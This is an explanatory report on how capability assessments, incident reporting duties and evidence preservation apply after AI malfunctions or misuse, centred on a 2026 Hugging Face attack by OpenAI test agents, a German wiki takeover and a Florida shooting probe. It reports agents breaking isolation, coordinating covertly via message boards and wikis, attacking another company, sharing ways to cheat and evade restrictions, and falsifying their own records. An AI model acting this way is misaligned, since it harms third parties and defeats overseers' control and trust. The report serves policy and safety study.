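# Assessing an AI system's dangerous capabilities after a malfunction or misuse

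## What a capability assessment after an incident asks

A capability assessment after an incident is meant to establish what an AI system could do, how much the system added to what people could have done without it, and whether, given both, the alleged course of events is plausible. Two investigations that opened in 2026 show how different the starting points can be.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, which gave each AI agent (a model that works through a task on its own with software tools) a program to break into. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.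 No person had asked them to do this, and METR concluded that they seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

The other case involves possible misuse by a person. Schneider (2026) reported in *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible* that Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a gunman killed two people and wounded six. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), which puts the wounded at five, reported that prosecutors had read chat logs in which the accused allegedly asked ChatGPT about weapons, ammunition and timing. OpenAI replied that the chatbot was "not responsible", as quoted in the headline of Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass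 shooting* (2026). The accused was awaiting trial at the time.

### The four questions

Whoever examines either case has to settle the same things:

1. Could the system perform the steps that people attribute to it?
2. Did it perform them?
3. Would someone have achieved them without it?
4. Could it happen again?

In the Hugging Face case, the event answers much of question 1 because it showed that the agents could do what they did. It is less clear what "the system" was. METR judged that the agents, working together, reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone, but added that the difficulty of some of those milestones is hard to gauge without further experiments. A later test of a single agent could therefore understate what the group could do. In the Florida case, the question has to address the specific accusation, because any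 chatbot can say something about firearms. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reports the attorney general's allegation that ChatGPT supplied tactical advice on weapons, timing and location. An assessor would have to ask whether the answers were correct and specific enough to count as tactical advice.

Question 2 is about records. METR reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and found at least 96 in which an agent had falsified part of its own record. The falsifications METR noticed were small tests, but it could not rule out others that were better hidden. The Florida logs come from an account that Ars Technica describes as linked to the suspect. Investigators still have to show who was typing, what ChatGPT replied, and whether the reader acted on the reply.

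The third question is about uplift, which is how much the AI system raises a person's chance of success compared with the same person working without it. This may well be the hardest question for the Florida prosecutors. The accused was a student at the university and presumably knew without help when the campus was busy, and a shop or a search engine can answer many questions about ammunition. Even shocking logs cannot settle the matter alone, because they record only what happened with the chatbot. In the Hugging Face case, no human attacker was trying to get in, so the useful question is whether a weaker model, or a single agent, would have got as far.

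Answering the last question requires knowing the cause. Florida has subpoenaed OpenAI about its policies for training the model on users' threats to harm themselves or others, Law360 reports. Those policies bear on how ChatGPT would respond to the next user who makes such threats. METR's agreement with OpenAI, by contrast, left out most of what an assessor would need to answer the question: whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training.

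That agreement shows how partial an investigation can be. It listed seven questions, about the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of actions, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last one, and the other six resemble questions that METR had proposed in an earlier post on how to investigate such events. Nearly all of them expand on the question "did it perform them?". None covers the most the models could do, or what would have happened with weaker models. The report is therefore strong evidence about the models' conduct, but it is not a full capability assessment.

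### What counts as an incident

An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm or came close to doing so (a near miss). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) uses the terms this way but acknowledges that no consensus definition exists. Individual laws define incidents more narrowly.

A malfunction is harmful behaviour by an AI system that neither the developer nor the user asked for. Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Wei and Heim mention a malfunction in which a system accidentally deleted all of a company's code, and a case of misuse in which criminals committed a $25.6 million fraud with AI help. The Hugging Face attack was a malfunction, and the Florida case was misuse if the allegations are true.

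The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, divides the ground differently. In its scheme, which Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set out, an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

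- injury or other harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

"Use" includes misuse, whether intentional or not. An AI hazard has the same definition except that the event "could plausibly lead to" such harm. The OECD counts near misses as hazards, so an event that Wei and Heim call an incident may be only a hazard for the OECD. For example, police arrested a teenager in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that he had used AI in the planning, according to *Tell me how to make a bomb*, an analysis by ICCT, a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague. If no attack took place and the AI did contribute, the OECD would classify the case as a hazard.

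The definition does not specify how likely harm must be to count as plausible, but the accompanying notes give some guidance. A risk counts to the extent that it could lead to an incident, and the hazard may lie in a system's design, training or operating context as well as in the model. The test therefore applies to a system in its setting. To meet it, an assessor has to name one of the four harms and give a sequence of steps from the event to that harm, none of which the evidence shows to be impossible.

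A label in an incident database does not establish what an AI system could do. The OECD runs a public monitor in which language models sort events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the models work from a summary of each event. That is reasonable for counting cases across countries, but a summary of an accusation contains no test of the system's capabilities.

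### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Three facts about a system can explain the same event. Threat capability is the system's ability to cause or enable serious harm, alone or with a user. Propensity is how often, under given conditions, the system does a harmful thing it is capable of. Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that restrict the use of a capability.

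Take the deleted code again, and suppose that the company had used an agent for a year without trouble before the agent wiped everything.

- *Capability alone.* Last month's model often tried to clear out old files but never managed to operate the deletion tool. The new model makes the same attempts and succeeds.
- *Propensity alone.* Both models could operate the tool. The old one tried to delete working code once in ten thousand tasks and the new one tries once in fifty.
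- *Safeguards alone.* The model is the same and so is its rate of attempts, but an engineer has switched off the step at which a person had to confirm each deletion.

Each version needs a different remedy, even though the damage is the same. If the problem was the missing confirmation step, a company that only retrains its model leaves that problem in place.

Real cases mix safeguards, capability and propensity. At OpenAI, the safeguard separating agents failed, and the attack also required considerable skill. On propensity, METR found that of 533 agents already active on the agents' message board, over 90% quickly joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their task. That rate describes agents that had already found the board and were surrounded by others joining in, whereas OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. Citing a propensity without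 such conditions can make it look almost arbitrarily high or low.

METR's wider work includes a June 2026 report (METR, 2026) that also treats agents' inclination to misbehave separately from whether their attempts could succeed against the safeguards in place. *Landmark new METR report*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, uses the detective's terms "means, motive and opportunity" for a similar division. The analogy is useful as long as "motive" isn't taken literally, because a propensity is a measured frequency and reporting it doesn't commit the assessor to a view about what the model wants.

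### How this differs from evaluation before release

Before a developer releases a model, its staff or outside testers usually assess whether the model could help cause serious harm. They imagine many ways this could happen and design tasks to represent them. They also work on elicitation, which means getting the model to show the most it can do.

An assessment after an incident examines the threat path that the incident followed, meaning the sequence of steps that must all succeed for the harm to occur. This makes the work more tractable, because the assessor can test only the steps on that path, but it also limits what the result shows. A finding that a chatbot added little to one shooting does not show that it would add little to other harms.

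The assessor also needs to examine the incident configuration, meaning the model version, instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards in force at the time. Testing today's model with today's filters does not establish what the earlier system could do, and the original may be unavailable. METR could not query the main model in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI stated that its own researchers could not either. About a year passed between the Florida shooting and the criminal investigation, long enough for a provider to replace a model. Strong elicitation is still useful, but mostly for question 4, where the most a system can do is relevant to what might happen next.

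An assessment also needs evidence, which somebody usually disputes. In a Brazilian case, police arrested a man in June 2026 after OpenAI allegedly alerted the FBI to conversations about killing his son, according to Daily Pakistan's *Man arrested for Planning Son’s Murder using ChatGPT*. His lawyer says the conversations were not serious. OpenAI reportedly gave investigators the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators cannot tell from this material whether the chatbot refused, merely answered or urged him on, and they can hardly begin to assess what it contributed. A court released the man after 54 days in custody, and prosecutors had filed no charges when the article appeared.

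Finally, the people who hold the evidence often have something to lose. OpenAI chose the dates that METR's investigation covered and had the right to redact any non-public information from the published report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about 400,000 dollars by its own estimate. It also admits that it worried a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no obvious reason to doubt the facts it reports, but it is less safe to infer anything from what the report leaves out.

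The two kinds of work can still inform each other. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers write a safety case before release, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in that argument, even if it causes no harm. If a developer has claimed that its model cannot help a technically able non-specialist carry out a cyberattack, and such a person does so with the model's help, investigators know which claim to re-examine. The scheme depends on precise claims because vague ones are hard to weaken. It also covers only publicly released systems and threats to national security, so it would probably not have covered an attack that began in a company's internal test.

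### Who carries it out, and what they want

The developer normally responds first and knows the system best. It wants to stop the behaviour and fix the cause, but it also benefits from a finding that limits its liability. OpenAI wrote its own report on the Hugging Face attack, and METR did not see the report before publication or check it. Outside evaluators such as METR want to learn how models behave and publish what they find, but they need access that the developer can refuse.

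Government bodies investigate incidents for different purposes. Wei and Heim distinguish learning, which aims to prevent the next accident, from accountability, which aims to correct or punish those responsible for the last one. They find that few reporting systems in other industries achieve both, because people who fear a fine are reluctant to volunteer what went wrong. A regulator with enforcement powers tends to focus on accountability. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents but has no regulatory power, tends to focus on learning, and companies take part more readily as a result. Ortega would give a single government agency access to the system to find the cause of an incident, and the power to impose changes on developers. Wei and Heim's evidence suggests that companies may be less forthcoming with such an agency, though Ortega would make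 reporting mandatory.

Police and prosecutors ask who is guilty. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, the Florida Attorney General's Office announced that its investigation would determine whether OpenAI bears criminal responsibility. Uthmeier said in the same statement that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". That claim goes well beyond what an initial review of chat logs can support, because it assumes that the advice made a difference.

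Legislatures want to know whether the law is adequate. Meyer (2026) reported in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that staff of the Government Accountability Office, which conducts investigations for the US Congress, posed as ordinary users to test four chatbots.

Whoever is in charge, the work follows roughly this order:

1. Establish what triggered the investigation and who has the power to demand records and access.
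2. Preserve the evidence, fix the incident configuration and reconstruct what the system did.
3. Write out the threat path and choose a framework for evaluating the capabilities it requires.
4. Test the system again for those capabilities.
5. Measure the uplift against other means that were available.
6. Decide whether the capabilities make the alleged course of events plausible.
7. Act on the finding, and check other systems for the same problem.
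8. State what remains uncertain.

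## What sets off an investigation and who has the power to carry it out

Developers have legal duties to report some incidents, but in several of the main cases of 2026 somebody else noticed first. Hugging Face detected the July attack and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Prosecutors in Florida started their investigation from chat logs. Volunteers searching the open web uncovered a third case, in which agents had taken over a German wiki, before OpenAI mentioned it publicly.

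How a case comes to light affects what investigators can do next. A volunteer sees only what agents left in public, and a victim has its own server records. The developer holds the model, its instructions and the logs of its actions, and anyone else needs legal power or the developer's consent to get them. Reporting duties are useful mainly because they can bring a case to someone with that legal power while the records still exist.

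### What developers must report

The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or that forms part of a medical device. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are the most capable models of the kind that run ChatGPT. Both duties concern a "serious incident", which Article 3(49) defines as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

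- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The list resembles the OECD's but lacks its category of hazards, so a near miss does not count as a serious incident.

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link, and within ten days. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The authority must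 act within seven days of the report, and its measures may include a product recall, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) names early warning as the first purpose of this duty. This is a little odd because the duty arises only after serious harm, so it can warn authorities about later cases of a problem but hardly about the first.

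Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines in days. It also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition doesn't include.

In the United States the duties come from individual states. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 all require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", a term that the three laws define identically, according to Arnold and Llerena. It has four categories:

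1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this causes death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The threshold for catastrophe is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
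4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three require actual harm. The table sets out the EU, California and New York duties.

| Duty | What triggers it | Who receives the report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
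| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Serious incident | Market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, when the rules on high-risk systems start |
| AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
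| Code of Practice (signatories) | Serious incident or serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office and national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
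| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

Most of these periods start when the provider becomes aware of the incident or discovers it, which leaves open whose awareness counts. In OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, one of its teams saw in late May an agent using an improvised message board, as well as internet access that the rules of the test forbade. The leaders who handled the response in July did not know that the board existed or what it meant. What the team saw in May was probably not reportable in itself, because it had harmed nobody. But a similar delay could occur between an engineer seeing real damage in a log and a manager understanding what it is.

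### The Hugging Face attack under these rules

California's law was in force in July 2026, and the attack injured nobody, so only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena find the first element, deception against OpenAI, debatable because one could also say that the agents simply used every available means to solve the task. The second element is arguably met because the test was meant to bring out hacking skills, not deception. They consider the third, a materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy because the monetary harm was limited and it is a long step from this attack to mass casualties.

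They wrote in July, when the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR later found that some agents had falsified their own records, which makes the first element easier to argue but helps less with the third. A lawyer for OpenAI could still argue that an attack on a website that hosts AI models shows greater hacking ability, as most new models do, and that this does not amount to a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

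The fourth category has a more basic problem. To know whether it must report an incident, a developer has to know whether its model deceived it and how much the event adds to catastrophic risk, which it would normally learn from an investigation. A company that investigates less will therefore find fewer reportable incidents. Arnold and Llerena note that even a legally required report can consist of little more than a date and a short summary.

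The attack, a break-in at another company, looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which the EU's Code of Practice gives companies five days to report. But one of the models was unreleased, and some legal experts hold that the AI Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The official says this happened here. The outlet expects companies to contest this broad reading in court. Even if courts accept it, the reading leaves out every case in which a model nearly escapes.

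The Florida shooting shows the limits of the state laws for misuse. If the allegations were true and the shooting had happened in California in 2026, OpenAI would have had no duty to report it under SB 53. The first and third categories would not apply because nobody stole the model's weights and OpenAI did not lose control of the model. Two deaths are far below the threshold of 50, and a chatbot that answers questions about ammunition is not deceiving its developer. In the EU, a signatory of the Code has ten days to report a death once it suspects that its model was involved.

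### The German wiki

In May 2026, AI agents began writing on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the agents were working on a test of web research, with supposedly controlled web access, and discovered that they could exchange messages through public wikis.

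The group that found the pages in late August included Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale. Seetharaman and Satter reported the findings for Reuters on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The agents had made more than 15,000 edits (later accounts give 17,000 or 18,000 posts). They shared ways to cheat on tasks, get past OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. When a moderator started deleting pages in June, the agents created backups.

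At first the evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI was circumstantial. About half had names that suggested a link with the company, much of the traffic came from Microsoft cloud servers that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees later visited the site repeatedly. The visits were perhaps the strongest evidence, since anyone can choose a name and many firms rent Microsoft's servers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards.

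The researchers also found attempts to tamper with the website itself. A security specialist at King's College London called this attempted hacking, a description OpenAI rejected. People familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had known about the episode for weeks, and that attempts inside the company to investigate more widely had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI said claims that its legal team had discouraged an investigation were false.

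OpenAI said it handled the wiki as a case of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended, and so treated it much like research findings it had shared before. For the Hugging Face attack, it said it followed the usual procedure for a security breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts this distinction, because the attack had security consequences for another company. It questions OpenAI's claim that no clear standard exists for reporting misalignment, since OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, but acknowledges that a dormant wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit neatly into any of the Code's categories.

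That seems right, since the most plausible category would be serious harm to property, and thousands of unwanted pages on a nearly abandoned site hardly amount to that. The episode comes closer to fitting California's fourth category. The agents were evading OpenAI's restrictions and hiding it, during a web research test that nobody had designed to elicit this behavior. But sharing answers to test questions shows little about the risk of catastrophe, so the category's last element probably isn't met. An investigator could have learned a lot from the episode about how well OpenAI could monitor its agents, but no rule clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone about it.

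Within about a week, Von Arx's group had found credible signs of agents on 23 other sites, Reuters reported, though she cautioned that every estimate was incomplete. The man who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis said that OpenAI had not contacted him.

On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary framework for such cases. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then decide whether to disclose it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed timetable. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI has said the Hugging Face case would have been complex. The Code of Practice, by contrast, sets its shortest deadlines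 for some of the gravest events.

The framework reveals cases that no law covers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes one from October 2025, in which a model that could not find the information it needed uploaded a file of its own to the internet and then tried to cite it as a source. OpenAI warned that the six reports it released with the framework do not show how often such incidents happen. An assessor should take this warning seriously because OpenAI chose which cases to publish.

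### What the European Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Articles 90 to 93 set out increasingly intrusive steps it can take.

Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can formally alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level.

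Under *Article 91*, the Commission may request the documents a provider must keep under the Act, and any further information it needs to judge whether the provider complies. The article also allows the scientific panel to ask the Commission to request information on the panel's behalf. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

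Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information is insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access through the provider's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its obligations, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can also ask the provider to reduce that risk. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

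Article 92 matters most for a capability assessment, because an assessor who suspects that the developer tested too little has to run the model. Documents can show only what the developer tested and what it concluded. The dispute about unreleased models is especially important here, since the main model in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. A company that denies the Act covers such a model will presumably also refuse to hand it over for testing.

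So far the Commission seems to have used only the power to request information. It sent its first requests in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, external testing and the monitoring of models on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The AI Office also opened a whistleblower tool and a complaints tool, so it can learn of an incident without relying on the developer.

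On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had since changed their practices. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

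Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained the reasons to journalists in Lisbon. She said the companies had filed incident reports, but these did not give the Commission an overall view, and it had sometimes learned of incidents from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. If so, tightening deadlines that start when a company becomes aware of an incident will not help much, because the company may never notice it.

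News reports differ on whether to call this an investigation. Punto Informatico writes that Virkkunen confirmed an investigation of both companies. In Lisbon she said that requests for information were the usual first action and that the Commission could also open investigations, which suggests that it had not yet formally done so. Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, have urged EU leaders to go further, with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. In an open letter, which Uuk summarises, they point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The request is reasonable, since a power to evaluate models is of little use without people who can evaluate them.

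### Who can investigate in the United States

The US federal government has no comparable power to demand a model and test it, so it relies on voluntary agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Such agreements can produce good technical work, but they help an investigator only while the company wants to cooperate.

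Federal bodies with broader tasks can still gather information. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can order companies to answer questions in writing, and in September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies about companion chatbots. Congress can summon witnesses and has its own investigators. Government Accountability Office staff have tested chatbots by posing as ordinary users, which required no company's permission but does not give access to internal records or unreleased models.

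The states have gone further in individual cases. Florida has subpoenaed OpenAI, as the previous section described. The Next Web reports that California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face attack and that 15 states have demanded that evidence about it be preserved. Attorneys general can use their general powers under criminal and consumer law, so they do not have to show that an event was a critical safety incident. However, they usually lack technical staff. They are also looking for violations of law, so a capability matters to them mainly as part of a chain of causation.

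Arnold and Llerena see a related problem in state reporting laws, some of which limit how far a state may share what it learns from assessments of a company's internal use of its models. They expect the federal government to take the lead where national security is at stake, but a state office might be unable to pass on a report that federal experts need. They would give authorities the power to investigate and to adjust by regulation what companies must report. To keep the burden manageable, a company could send a short notice first and a full report once it has dealt with the emergency. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI says it is working on its own proposals for reporting incidents to the US government.

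### Ortega's incident regime

Most laws define incidents by listing harms, but Ortega's 2025 proposal defines them in relation to the claims in a developer's safety case. The proposed regime has three phases.

1. *Preparation.* Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", a safety case limited to threats such as large cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It divides the broad claim that the model is safe into narrower ones and supports each with evidence.
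2. *Rapid response.* When the developer discovers an event that weakens one of these claims, it must notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. The agency can coordinate emergency containment.
3. *Hardening defences.* The agency investigates the cause. It can query the model extensively, examine some of its internal workings, and read the developer's documents and test results. It can then require changes from all relevant developers, including those that had no incident.

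Investigations start earlier than under the laws in the table, and investigators get deeper access. The third phase is also unusual because it treats one company's incident as evidence about other companies. If a technique for getting around one model's safeguards might work on similar models, ordering only the first company to fix the problem makes little sense.

Ortega defends each part by comparison with industries he calls "security-critical", namely nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous biological agents. He argues from their worst cases. A collision between two aircraft at Tenerife killed 583 people in 1977, an anthrax leak from a Soviet laboratory killed 68 in 1979, and a 1975 US government report estimated that the worst nuclear accident would kill about 3,000 people within a short time. He did not think the AI systems of early 2025 posed such threats, but he expected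 that later ones might, and he concludes that these industries' incident regimes are promising templates.

The comparison supports some parts of the proposal better than others. Those industries report near misses, and the case for doing the same with AI is strong, because it is better to learn from a near miss than from a disaster. But a similar number of possible deaths does not mean that the same procedures will work. The operator of a reactor or an aircraft usually knows when something has gone wrong, whereas Seetharaman and Satter report that the attack on Hugging Face went undetected for more than a week. A 24-hour limit that starts at discovery would not have shortened that delay. Ortega would also give one agency the work that aviation divides between two. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, and the Federal Aviation Administration makes the rules that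 follow.

A more serious objection is that if an incident is an event that weakens a claim, developers have an incentive to make fewer claims. A company could write a thin safety case that says nothing specific about how its agents behave and have almost nothing to report, while a more careful competitor filed a notice every week. Ortega makes this problem worse by expressly leaving open which threats a case should cover. Arnold and Llerena notice the same difficulty with laws that tie reporting to risk assessments, where companies gain by doing less assessment unless the law sets minimum requirements for it. Under Ortega's regime, the agency would similarly have to prescribe a minimum set of claims and reject cases too vague for any evidence to weaken.

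Under such a list, OpenAI might have had to report the wiki. If it had been obliged to claim that its agents could not communicate outside the channels it monitored, the first few messages on DseWiki would have weakened that claim. OpenAI would then have had 24 hours after finding them to notify the agency, whether or not anyone had been harmed. The regime would have to cover internal tests, and Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use as well. The agency would also need a way to sort the notices, because almost any surprising result weakens some claim a little, and a company that runs tens of thousands of agents will see many of them.

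## Preserving the evidence and reconstructing what the system did

Evidence about an AI system can disappear within days, often because someone is trying to stop the damage. On 4 July 2026, agents at OpenAI generated so much traffic that they brought down an internal package repository, a server from which programs fetch software components. OpenAI began a security investigation the next day, and on 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of the repository. OpenAI says the switch erased every message that agents had left for one another on the old one. Two days later, other agents set up a new message board on the replacement, and by 11 July hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face. When METR investigated the attack, it saw only one transcript from before the wipe.

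Replacing the server was a reasonable response to a security problem, and nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted to destroy evidence. But a copy of the old contents might have shown how long the agents had been communicating, and about what.

### What to freeze

An investigator needs the whole incident configuration and records of what happened under it. The examples in the table come from METR's report.

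| What to preserve | Why investigators need it | In the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, or at least its exact version | To test the same model again | About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public one |
| System instructions and the task | To find out whether anyone asked for the behaviour | The instructions told agents to use one specified weakness in the target program and no other |
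| Tools, permissions and computing budget | To establish what the system could reach, and for how long | Agents had permission to install software packages, and some could run for days |
| Safeguard settings | To tell a safeguard that failed from one that was off | OpenAI had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's filters against hacking for the test |
| Full transcripts, including the model's reasoning | To reconstruct actions and the reasons given for them | Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (fragments of words) |
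| Network, server and account logs | To check the transcripts against records kept elsewhere | Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own side |

Some of these items may be preserved in a form that is of little use to investigators. After the attack, OpenAI "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the research model, which kept it from doing further harm but also kept METR from running it. Investigators need to be able to run the model in a secure setting, with the same tools attached. In a misuse case, they also need both sides of each conversation, but the Brazilian police reportedly received a suspect's messages without ChatGPT's replies.

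The date of a copy also matters. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had obtained administrator rights on the computers that hosted it, so they could have edited or deleted messages before the copy was made. METR thinks this unlikely, because it saw agents try and fail to delete messages and they had little reason to do so, but it could not rule it out. A copy made on 13 July, when Hugging Face shut the agents out, would have left less doubt about whether messages had been changed.

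### When a provider may alter the system

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to inform the authorities before altering the system as part of an investigation. Suppose software for screening job applicants has rejected every applicant over 50. If the provider retrains the model to see whether the problem goes away, without keeping a copy of the original, nobody can examine the original fault.

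The rule requires notice but not permission, so a provider could notify the authority in the morning and retrain the model that afternoon. An authority that wants a copy has to respond quickly. Read literally, the rule also applies only to changes made as part of an investigation, so it doesn't cover routine updates to models and filters. Companies make these often, and they can destroy the same evidence. Taking a system out of service is usually a safer way to stop the harm, because it leaves the system unchanged.

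The Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. That may be too short, since a six-month duty would have expired well before Florida opened its criminal investigation of OpenAI.

The United States has no equivalent federal rule for AI. A proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to the German broadcaster DW. Arnold and Llerena, quoted by the news site Common Dreams, take aviation as their model. Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records for the National Transportation Safety Board. After an AI incident, the evidence is mostly data on rented computers, and somebody may delete it to save money, so a duty to preserve it would have to apply immediately.

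### Assigning each step to an AI, a person or ordinary software

Once the records are safe, the investigator can put the events in order, which can be hard even with complete transcripts. The transcripts from the Hugging Face attack gave approximate times for the start and end of each agent's run but none for individual actions. METR had to estimate when each action happened, and checked its method against 20 actions for which OpenAI retrieved the exact time.

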